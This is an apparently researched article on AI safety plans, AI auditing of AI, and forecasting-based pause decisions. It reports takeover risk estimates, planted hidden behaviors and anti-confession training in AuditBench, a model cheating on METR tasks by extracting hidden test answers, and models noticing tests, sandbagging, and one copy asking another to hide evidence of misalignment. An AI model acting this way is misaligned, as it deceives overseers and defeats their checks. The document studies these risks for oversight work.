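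If AI cannot extend the company's lead, the company still has the lead it started with, so the plan is weaker but could still work. The plan also loses little if AI cannot help with defense, which Larsen and Greenblatt already give low priority. Any improvements AI made to human institutions would have little time to take effect. The company does need AI systems that are good at judgment and philosophical reasoning, because they will make the strategic decisions after the handoff. Larsen and Greenblatt worry most that AI systems will lack this ability, which researchers find hard to train and test.

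The roadmap offers some alternatives for when a handoff looks too dangerous, but they still need a great deal of help from AI or other companies. The company could try to emulate human brains on computers so that people could think at AI speed. The roadmap gives a very tentative guess of three to five years for this with enormous amounts of AI labor, which makes it almost hopeless under Plan C. The company could also stop and let its rivals overtake it, then give them its safety research. Larsen and Greenblatt think chief executives would almost certainly refuse, and the rivals might ignore the research.

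Plan C would be risky even if the company did everything right. Larsen and Greenblatt concede that takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome, though their estimates differ widely. Hamamoto reports that Larsen puts the chance of takeover under Plan C at roughly 70% and Greenblatt at about 20%. They also expect real companies to do worse than the plan, probably by building more capable AI too quickly and remaining nominally in charge for too long. The handoff would then happen by accident, when people can no longer follow what the AI systems are doing.

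### What the developers have published

AI companies have published less detailed plans, and these rely even more on alignment research. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* criticizes Google DeepMind's 2025 technical safety plan by listing what has to be true for it to succeed. Someone has to know which capabilities are dangerous, and the tests have to reveal those capabilities if a model has them. Google also plans to use AI to help align more capable AI. These helpers must be aligned, or people must be able to notice when they are not, or their misalignment must not matter for some other reason. Google will also have to spend enough of its compute on alignment research.

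If AI could not help with alignment, Google would lose its way of dealing with systems too capable for people to check unaided. AI help with testing matters less, at least at first, because people can design and run many tests for dangerous capabilities themselves. According to the critique, the plan also needs enough time to develop safeguards after stronger capabilities appear. Competitors could leave Google without that time, so Google has reason to care about AI that helps with verification or negotiation, even though its plan does not depend on it.

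*The Checklist* (2024), by Anthropic safety researcher Sam Bowman, gives his best guess at what the company has to accomplish. It divides the work into three periods. In the second, AI systems at around human level do much of the safety research needed for their successors, and people have to make sure that they can rely on the results. This period is close to the second and third phases of the roadmap, and it fails the test at the same point.

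OpenAI described a similar approach in 2022. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarized it as a form of using relatively unaligned AI to align AI. His colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagreed with the approach but strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish it, and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. In a more general statement of its safety principles in March 2025, OpenAI said that it looks for safety methods that become more effective as models become more capable.

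### A halt before any help from AI

MIRI rejects relying on AI for the hard parts of alignment, a step that all these plans share. Its governance researchers want countries to build an "off switch" in advance, meaning the ability to monitor, assess and restrict frontier AI development by law. They think an eventual halt is the most credible way to avoid human extinction. They have also drafted an international agreement that would prevent superintelligence until people can develop it safely.

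This plan does not require any category of AI labor. Existing AI systems might help locate chips, for instance, but inspectors could do without them. The plan depends on political will and on the halt lasting long enough for people to find another solution.

An AI Futures Project author wrote in a discussion of AI 2040 that Plan S might even be better than Plan A. In the scenario's version of Plan S, as Hamamoto describes it, countries ban research into better algorithms and track most existing AI chips. Secret projects appear in many places, but AI research becomes taboo among computer scientists and progress is at least ten times slower. The authors still prefer Plan A because they think even a well-run halt would plausibly collapse within a decade or so, after which the race would restart with less alignment research done than under Plan A.

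One commenter pointed out another weakness in Plan S, which is that chip factories continue to expand slowly, so if the halt ended, more computing power would be available and the takeoff would be faster. The commenter suggested reducing chip production and banning research into more efficient chips, so that anyone who left the agreement would need as long as possible to catch up.

Others think that Plan A's restrictions are too weak. Plan A would have most progress come from more computing power, because governments can switch off a data center but cannot recall a leaked algorithm. A critic replied that researchers may still discover an algorithm efficient enough to make modest hardware dangerous. He wants to penalize sharing new AI knowledge or, preferably, ban the research. A co-author of the plan answered that limits on speech would also make it harder for the public to judge whether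 AI is safe.

People who favor a halt have to explain what the extra time is for. Another commenter suggested using it to make people more intelligent, because alignment may be far harder than the authors think. The author who replied considered it almost impossible to raise most people's intelligence that much in less than about 30 years. If so, a halt of one decade would help much less than one of several decades, and Plan S would need the durability that the authors doubt it has.

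### How lead time changes the answer

One might expect AI labor to matter most for restraint when lead time is long and for alignment research when it is short. The table shows what happens to each plan when AI cannot do one kind of work. The entries are judgments based on the steps each plan describes and on the assumption that alignment is hard enough for human researchers to need help.

| Plan | Alignment research | Testing and monitoring AI | Restraint | Defense | Civilizational competence |
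|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2040*: Plan A | Fails | Fails | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |
| Plan B | Fails | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Little change |
| Roadmap (Plan C) | Fails | Probably fails | Weaker | Little change | Little change |
| Plan D | Fails | Weaker | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Developers' plans | Fails | Weaker | Little change | Little change | Little change |
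| MIRI's halt | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Plan B needs alignment research because its extra years only postpone the problem. By 2031 in the scenario, advisers are pressing the president either to hand off to AI or to escalate toward war. Governments can sabotage each other without AI, though AI could make the sabotage more effective and help protect the United States from retaliation. Plan D leaves too little time for most uses to have much effect, because AI research goes from 5 times today's speed in early 2030 to 10,000 times about a year later.

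Contrary to the expectation, AI help with alignment research is essential at every lead time in the table except in MIRI's halt, where nobody relies on AI at all. According to Hamamoto, Lifland estimates that safety work gets 200 researcher-years and the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for a year under Plan D. Under Plan A, which has a longer lead, it gets a million researcher-years and 100 billion chip-years. Computing power grows 200,000-fold while human effort grows 5,000-fold, so a longer lead makes alignment research more dependent on AI.

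The expectation about restraint is true in one sense, but almost by definition. Plan A has a long lead because governments restrain AI development, so restraint is bound to matter there. AI systems contribute only some of that restraint, and they arrive after the governments have made the deal. The uses that clearly become more important with more time are defense and better institutions, because people need time to adopt the new tools.

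AI labor for restraint may help a company most when its lead is short. If the company is three months ahead and its AI systems can gain it another three, it has twice as long to do safety research. But Larsen and Greenblatt warn that AI may not be very useful for many of the direct methods, such as surveillance and cyber operations, until well into the second phase, when the company may be only months from Min-H. The company would have to start earlier, using weaker systems for tasks they can already do, such as demonstrating dangerous capabilities to officials who could give it more time.

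## Using AI to test and audit other AI systems

Before a company can demonstrate a dangerous capability to officials, or decide that its AI systems are ready for a handoff, someone has to test those systems. Capability tests measure how well a model can do tasks such as breaking into a network or carrying out a research project. Alignment audits look for behavior that the developers did not intend and that the model may hide. In both cases, evaluators choose a threat, write test tasks, get the best performance they can from the model, and score it. They then use the results to make an argument to the person who has to decide. AI systems already do much of the work between choosing the threat and making the argument.

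### Choosing a threat and writing the tasks

Companies usually start from a short list of threats. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, rates OpenAI's models on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement. AI systems could suggest threats that people have missed, which would be valuable because later steps can't make up for a threat that nobody tests. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated R&D, it found that Anthropic's argument had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

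AI already writes test material on a large scale. Petri, an auditing agent from 2025, expands a short instruction into a long conversation to probe how a model behaves. Tests that compare models with people are harder to automate. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR hired programmers and timed them to find out how hard its programming tasks are. One task, speeding up a tool for simulating trades, takes people about eight hours. AI might write a similar task in minutes, but timing a programmer on it would still take about eight hours.

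The test tasks can give misleading results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of them come from public sources and may have leaked into training data, which would inflate scores. Most tests of research ability cover software engineering, and few cover choosing which ideas to pursue.

### Drawing out what a model can do

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the evaluators set the test up badly. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* treats a score as the joint result of the model, its settings, the scoring method and the "harness", the software that connects the model to its tools. A small change to any of these can change how models rank. Evaluators also need a model that will not refuse the tasks. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a "railfree" version from OpenAI, presumably one without the usual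 safeguards, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own harness.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much an auditor's tools matter by planting flaws in models for the auditor to find. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They planted each behavior through either example conversations that showed it or invented documents that described it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. This gave them 56 models whose hidden behaviors they already knew.

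An AI auditor built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if another AI model judged any of them correct. With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Letting it dictate the first words of the model's reply made almost no difference. When a second AI model wrote many varied prompts to use with this technique, the success rate rose to 51.6%, and the best tool of this type reached 58.0%. Tools that examine a model's internal workings did less well, and one meant to steer the model toward honesty reduced the rate to 22.3%.

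This is good evidence that more AI labor can improve an audit, because the second model's prompts made most of the difference. But the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained with documents, and its average implies a rate of only about 31% on models trained with example conversations. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, since an auditor with no answer key would have to work out which guess was right. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so newer auditors may do better, although newer models may also hide more. A score for human auditors with the same tools and time would show whether 58% is good.

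These results also depended on the choice of threat. Petri's standard instructions mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, and giving the auditor Petri's transcripts lowered its overall success rate to 30.9%. But with the transcripts, the auditor recognized models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that produced good evidence did not always help, because the auditor sometimes used them too little, mistook noise for evidence, or guessed wrong despite having the right evidence.

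### Scoring, and the case of GPT-5.6 Sol

Evaluators can score answers with fixed checks, such as software tests, or ask an AI model to judge them. Fixed checks may reject a correct answer over a formatting error, while an AI judge is more flexible but may be biased. Both methods have trouble with a model that breaks the rules.

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains it as the time people would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. When METR tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task Sol submitted code that revealed information about the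 hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer.

METR's standard method, which counts cheating attempts as failures, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but this left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

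Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate a model's ability, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, but counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI R&D, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. OpenAI had supplied those scores, so the outside evaluation relied partly on the developer's own evidence. AI could help evaluators catch more cheating, but people would still have to decide how to count it.

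### When models notice the test

Chan and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly recognize when they are being evaluated and adjust their behavior, so tests may underestimate misalignment. METR saw signs of this in Sol, which showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment.

Passing a safety test is much weaker evidence if a misaligned model can recognize the test and behave well. Suppose, as an invented example, that evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and their test exposes a misaligned model 90% of the time. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 1%. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that a misaligned model would recognize the test and behave well. The test would then expose it only 18% of the time, and a pass would lower the chance only to about 8%. Repeating the test would add little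 if the model recognized it every time. Capability tests have a similar weakness, because a model could deliberately underperform.

Sol misbehaved fairly openly, which made METR more confident that OpenAI could catch worse behavior. OpenAI monitored its internal use of the model, reported incidents to METR, and avoided training against the model's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), because that could teach a model to conceal its intentions. But in some of those incidents, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. If later models seem much better behaved, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. It thinks ordinary tests before release cannot resolve this, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

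Some of that access now exists. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read those models' raw chains of thought.

Records of ordinary work are also useful because they give a model fewer signs that it is being tested. At Anthropic, a second system reads agents' transcripts after the monitor has checked their actions. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passes about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people.

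### Indicators from inside the companies

Tests reveal little about how much of its research a company has handed to AI, or whether people still understand and control that research. Chan and colleagues propose 14 indicators to track both. They are especially interested in the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

| Indicator | What it could show |
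|---|---|
| 1. Scores on AI R&D tests | Whether models improve faster at capabilities research than at safety research |
| 2. Trials of people, AI systems and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the results |
| 3. Staged attempts to subvert research | How often the company's oversight catches them |
| 4. Misalignment tests | How much oversight the models need |
| 5. Compute needed to reach a fixed score | How fast AI is progressing |
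| 6. Staff surveys | Where researchers think AI makes them more productive |
| 7. AI use in high-stakes decisions | How much AI influences choices such as which models to train |
| 8. Researchers' use of time | How much time people spend on oversight |
| 9. Defects in AI-produced work | How many errors get past each level of review |
| 10. Real attempts at subversion | Whether AI systems sabotage experiments or hide misbehavior |
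| 11. Number and performance of researchers | Whether enough skilled people remain to oversee the work |
| 12. Distribution of compute | Whether the company runs more AI for its own research |
| 13. Compute's share of research spending | Whether AI is replacing human labor |
| 14. Lists of permissions | What AI systems may do without human approval |

The indicators are most useful together. For example, if AI had a growing role in high-stakes decisions while its work contained more defects, that would be more worrying than either change alone. Some of the data are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect them in confidence, perhaps publishing only industry totals. According to CSET, current evidence on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

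AI could do much of the data collection, for instance by sorting compute use into categories or tracing defects to their source. Anthropic has gone further and used its own models to rate how far AI has automated its research, which produced the 26% figure for work that Claude "leads". A model that overestimated Claude's contribution would raise this figure without any change in the research. Replacing the rating model with a newer one could also change the figure, and an outsider could mistake that for progress in automation. Anthropic could guard against both problems by having people rate a random sample and by running the old and new models side by side for a while.

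Other measures are inconclusive. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the twelvefold productivity gain that Anthropic employees reported was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR estimated from benchmarks that the pace of progress had only about doubled. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. His conclusion assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with him. Claude checked his mathematics, but no human reviewer did.

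These figures measure different things, so they can all be roughly right. But none is precise enough to show reliably whether Anthropic had reached the acceleration threshold in its safety policy.

### From evidence to a decision

A safety case has to connect the results to a claim that the system is safe enough. AI could draft the argument, link each claim to its evidence and look for gaps. It could also produce a fluent argument with a flaw that tired reviewers overlook.

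Anthropic's risk reports are close to safety cases, and METR's reviews of them show what careful human readers can catch. METR judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to its sample size, coarse questions and framing. An AI reviewer could probably check for such faults routinely. Even a sound argument may not apply to later models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers models up to Claude Opus 4.6, but not the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

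The wording of a report can also mislead. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report called the speedup from AI significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If Anthropic had wanted it to, an AI system with access to both versions of the risk report could have pointed out the difference in wording.

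Outside reviewers can only partly address this because the companies control their access. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post on Sol. METR says their review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

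The time people have to read results may become the next limit on audits. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more code. Similarly, AI systems could run a thousand times as many audit tests, but the people who approve a training run would still have limited time to study the results.

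### Can AI vouch for AI?

If people do not trust a model enough to deploy it without an audit, it is unclear why they should trust another model to do the audit. The two may come from the same company and have similar flaws. This is a much bigger problem when the auditor finds nothing than when it reports a flaw. If it reports that a model has a secret loyalty, a person can rerun the conversation and check, but if it reports finding nothing, people have to trust that it searched competently and honestly.

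One response is to use several independent models. If two auditors each miss 20% of flaws and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 4%, but if they always miss the same flaws, the second auditor adds nothing. Real models seem to be somewhere in between, and those from different companies are less independent than they look. The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs* describes a study of more than 130 models by researchers in Tübingen, Hyderabad and Stanford. As models became more capable, their errors became more alike, and models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for real differences in performance.

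People can also check a random sample of the auditor's work, which is a good way to find common errors but not rare ones. If one verdict in 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including a wrong one. The sample also has to be random. The 50 or so transcripts that reach people at Anthropic each week are the highest-priority cases, so they provide little evidence of what the monitors miss. Spot checks also help only if the person checking can recognize the error.

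The most useful reply is to test the auditor on problems with known answers, as AuditBench does. Chan and colleagues propose a similar test of a company's internal oversight, in which evaluators tell an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert backdoors and count how often the company notices. Such tests directly measure how much an auditor misses, but only for flaws that people thought to plant. AuditBench's results depended heavily on which of two methods the researchers used to plant the behavior, and misalignment that arises during ordinary training may not resemble what either method produces.

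Together, these checks can justify using AI auditors to search for problems and decide where people should look, but they do not yet justify treating an AI audit that finds no problems as strong evidence that a highly capable model is safe.

### Where auditing becomes alignment research

Auditing overlaps with alignment research, while capability testing is fairly separate from it. AuditBench's tools include methods for reading and altering a model's internal activity, which researchers also use to study how models work and to change their behavior. The main difference is that an audit informs a decision about a model, while alignment research is meant to improve it, though a single experiment can serve both purposes.

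If developers train a model until it passes an audit, they may remove the flaw it found or merely teach the model to hide it, and they can no longer use the same audit to tell which. Companies therefore have reason to keep some audits out of training and have separate staff run them.

An auditor that could reliably find well-hidden misalignment would also solve much of the alignment problem, because developers could use it to see which training methods work. This kind of auditing may therefore become possible no earlier than automated alignment research, but AI can already help write capability tests, run them and catch cheating.

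## AI forecasting and the decision to pause or continue

An audit can only examine a model that exists, so before a company starts its next large training run, it needs a forecast of what the new model will be able to do and whether the safeguards will work. Managers who approve a run make some forecast of this kind, even if they never write down a number.

AI systems could produce the forecast quickly and cheaply. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, hiring a team of superforecasters (people with exceptional records of predicting events) costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI forecaster could update its estimate after every new test result, and a company could give it confidential data that the company would not share with a public forecasting site.

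### From a probability to an action

A company that wants to base the decision on a forecast has to settle several things in advance. It has to choose a forecaster and a question that will have a clear answer, such as "If we start this training run in March, will any of our agents reach the open internet without permission before September?" It also has to set the probability at which it will stop, and decide what it will stop and what would let it start again. If it set the threshold only after seeing the forecast, it could always find a reason to accept the forecast probability and continue.

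Whether a model will cause a catastrophe is a poor forecasting question because a "yes" would be confirmed too late to be useful. Forecasters can instead predict a warning sign, such as an agent escaping onto the internet, but then someone has to judge how often that sign leads to catastrophe. If there is a 20% chance of an escape, and one escape in ten would end in catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe by this route is 2%. Forecasters can build up a track record of predicting escapes, but they can hardly build one for judging how often escapes end in catastrophe.

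If a company cancels a training run because an AI forecasts a high risk that an agent will escape, nobody finds out whether the agent would have escaped. An AI that always exaggerates the risk may therefore never be proved wrong. The company can partly solve this by having the same AI forecast the risk from smaller runs that will go ahead regardless.

Forethought also suggests that AI systems with strong, trusted track records could lead different parties to similar expectations. A company and its regulator might accept the same forecaster even if neither trusted the other's estimates.

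### What a warning is worth

In a hypothetical example, a catastrophe causes a loss of 100 units, while a pause causes a loss of 5 and eliminates the risk. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, continuing has an expected loss of 100*p*, so the company should pause when *p* is above 5%. Its initial estimate is 4%, so it continues, with an expected loss of 4.

Now suppose the company can get a warning before it decides. The warning sounds in 80% of the cases where continuing would lead to catastrophe (its sensitivity) and in 20% of the cases where it would not (its false alarm rate). It therefore sounds with probability

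0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.2 = 0.224

and the risk, given that it sounds, is 0.032 / 0.224, or 14.3%. The company pauses. If the warning stays silent, the risk is only 1.0% and the company continues. On average, pauses cost it 0.224 × 5 = 1.12 and missed catastrophes cost it 0.008 × 100 = 0.80. The total is 1.92, less than half of the original loss.

The table shows how this changes with the warning's sensitivity if the false alarm rate stays at 20%.

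| Sensitivity | Risk if the warning sounds | Risk if it is silent | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | – | – | 4.00 |
| 25% | 4.95% | 3.8% | 4.00 |
| 40% | 7.7% | 3.0% | 3.44 |
| 80% | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.92 |
| 100% | 17.2% | 0% | 1.16 |

At a sensitivity of 40%, the company still pauses about as often as before, but it misses most of the catastrophes, so nearly three-quarters of the benefit is lost. At 25%, the warning carries a little information but has no value, because even when it sounds, the risk stays just below 5% and the company does what it would have done without it.

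Because catastrophes are rare, six out of seven alarms are false even for the warning with 80% sensitivity. After several unnecessary pauses, a company may start to ignore the warning. If it ignored half of the alarms at random, its expected loss would rise from 1.92 to 2.96, so unwillingness to pause can reduce the benefit of forecasting, just as low sensitivity can.

The decision also depends on how much the company loses by pausing. If a rival would overtake it during the pause, and it values that loss at another 15 units, the total loss rises to 20 units and the threshold for pausing rises to 20%. A warning that puts the risk at 14.3% then no longer changes the decision. These figures also assume that a pause removes all of the risk, which makes pausing look better than it may be. If a pause that lost the company 5 units removed only half of the risk, the company should pause only if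 the risk was above 10%.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters. A test of the hypothesis that the top system, from the startup Cassi AI, was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, and the values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. A high p-value means only that the data do not rule out equal accuracy.

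Some of ForecastBench's questions come automatically from data series such as stock prices. AI systems caught up with superforecasters on these in May. The others come from prediction markets and similar sites, and more often require judgment about one-off events. Cassi's system now ranks above the superforecasters' median forecast on those as well. But the entrants also receive the market's current price, so a system can do well by mostly copying it. That wouldn't work for a question about one company's next training run, which has no market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked whether anyone had improved on the market price. Of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 11, 442 scored worse than the price, and none reliably beat it after a correction for the number of comparisons, though Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came close.

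The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. Good Judgment specializes in superforecasting, so it has an interest in the result. In *Not So Fast*, the company complains that the benchmark compares improving AI systems with human forecasts from a single round in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its method of accounting for this gap becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

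Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids this problem by giving the same new questions to AI systems and to its professional forecasters, or "Pros", who have excellent records on the site. The bots cannot see the Pros' answers. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* explains how it compares a team of ten Pros with a team of the ten best bots. For a yes-or-no question that resolves "yes", the bots' score is

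100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

so zero is a tie and a negative score means that the bots did worse. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
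| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published in December. Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its Pros by mid-2027, and the teams are already nearly level. The best individual forecasters are still human. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer tournament, down from nine in spring.

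On September 5, 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants. A forecaster who works with Preseen, one of the AI startups in these competitions, cautions in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that such results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

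Simply adding more AI labor does not improve these forecasts. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the ten best bots. To choose which forecasters to include, a company would need their records on similar questions.

### Predicting the results of AI research

Forecasts about elections and car sales are weak evidence of whether AI can predict what happens in an AI laboratory. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and asked a model which one had scored better on the paper's benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool that searched for and summarized related papers.

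The trained system was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs. GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time did no better than chance without the training, even with the same search tool. Training the model to write out its reasoning first did not help, probably because the reasoning it learned from was poor.

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing and gave them a small sample of the harder pairs, 45 in total. Five people judged each pair, and their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), compared with 29 (64.4%) for the system. The best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, would have reached 60%. The system scored 63.6% on unpublished ideas, which could not have leaked into its training data.

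More recent work suggests that experience with real experiments greatly helps models forecast results. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), by researchers at Amazon and several universities, covers more than 2,600 experiments that used over 171,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. The researchers asked models to rank possible changes to an AI system by how well they would work. Giving a model lessons from earlier experiments improved its ranking, sometimes more than switching models or allowing longer reasoning did. If this also holds for safety tests, an AI company's private records would give it a large forecasting advantage, and an outside forecaster would need access to them.

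All of these systems choose between ideas, but a decision to pause depends on how capable and how dangerous a new model will be. A forecaster could rank every proposed training method correctly without knowing either. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small trained models matched or beat leading ones at a similar task, but the paper warns that its experiments do not yet establish how useful such predictions are in actual research.

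This kind of forecasting also has a drawback, because saving researchers from failed experiments speeds up capabilities research at least as easily as safety research. In the Amazon experiments, when an automated research agent was given lessons from the same research setting, the best improvement it found was 15.8% larger than without them, with the same number of attempts. So a company that builds such a forecaster to decide when to pause may also get to the point where it should pause sooner than it otherwise would have.

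### Why the skill may not carry over to catastrophes

Most of the evidence comes from questions that resolve soon. The spring Metaculus tournament asked about events between January and May 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. Accuracy usually falls as forecasts reach further ahead. The Hindustan Times article describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters distinguished what would happen from what would not about as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

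Catastrophes are also too rare to show which forecasts are right. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of each training run at 2% and another puts it at 8%. In the example above, the first would tell the company to continue and the second would tell it to pause. Ten safe runs in a row would have an 82% chance of happening under the lower estimate and a 43% chance under the higher one, so they would favor the lower estimate by less than two to one. This calculation assumes that every run carries the same risk. In reality, each run produces a more capable model, which makes the earlier runs even weaker evidence.

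A good general record does not settle this either. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to predict long-term threats to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their answers to 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and the two groups were equally accurate overall. Their short-term accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer either group where they disagree about long-term risks.

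AI progress seems to be especially hard to forecast. Astral Codex Ten reports that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, famous open problems in mathematics, that year. Good forecasters usually start from how often something happened in the past and adjust slightly, which may work badly when progress is speeding up. Some experts see no special problem, because AI capabilities are correlated and the misses may amount to one large mistake rather than many. In either case, a company that relies on such forecasts needs to worry, because underestimating capability could hide the risk it wants to measure.

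A pause decision also requires a conditional forecast, which predicts what will happen if the company takes a given action. According to an Astral Codex Ten post, the Forecasting Research Institute had found about a year earlier that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

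Even a correct conditional forecast can lead to the wrong decision. If companies tend to pause when their tests look alarming, those that pause may have more accidents that year than those that continue, even though pausing prevented some accidents. A company deciding whether to pause needs to know how pausing would change its own risk. Nobody can observe the same company both pausing and continuing, so the institute is testing AI forecasters on a computer strategy game, in which researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play it again.

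AI companies could similarly test an AI system by giving it only old information and asking it to forecast events that have since happened. Developers already use such tests to improve their bots. But in *AI Forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus says it distrusts claims of superforecaster performance based on these tests, because later information often leaks into the material.

A misaligned AI system might forecast elections honestly but understate the danger of training its successor. Its record on elections therefore would not show whether to trust its forecasts of that danger.

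These difficulties are least serious for near-term warning signs. For example, forecasters could be asked whether an agent will break out of its test environment this month. That question is fairly clear and covers a short period, and after a few incidents there would be a base rate to work from. AI forecasters might do well on such questions if they had access to the company's records. People would still have to judge how many such incidents would justify stopping, which is much less certain.

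### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training at least twice in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August pause to the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, and to preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The company had already slowed Astra's release on August 7. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

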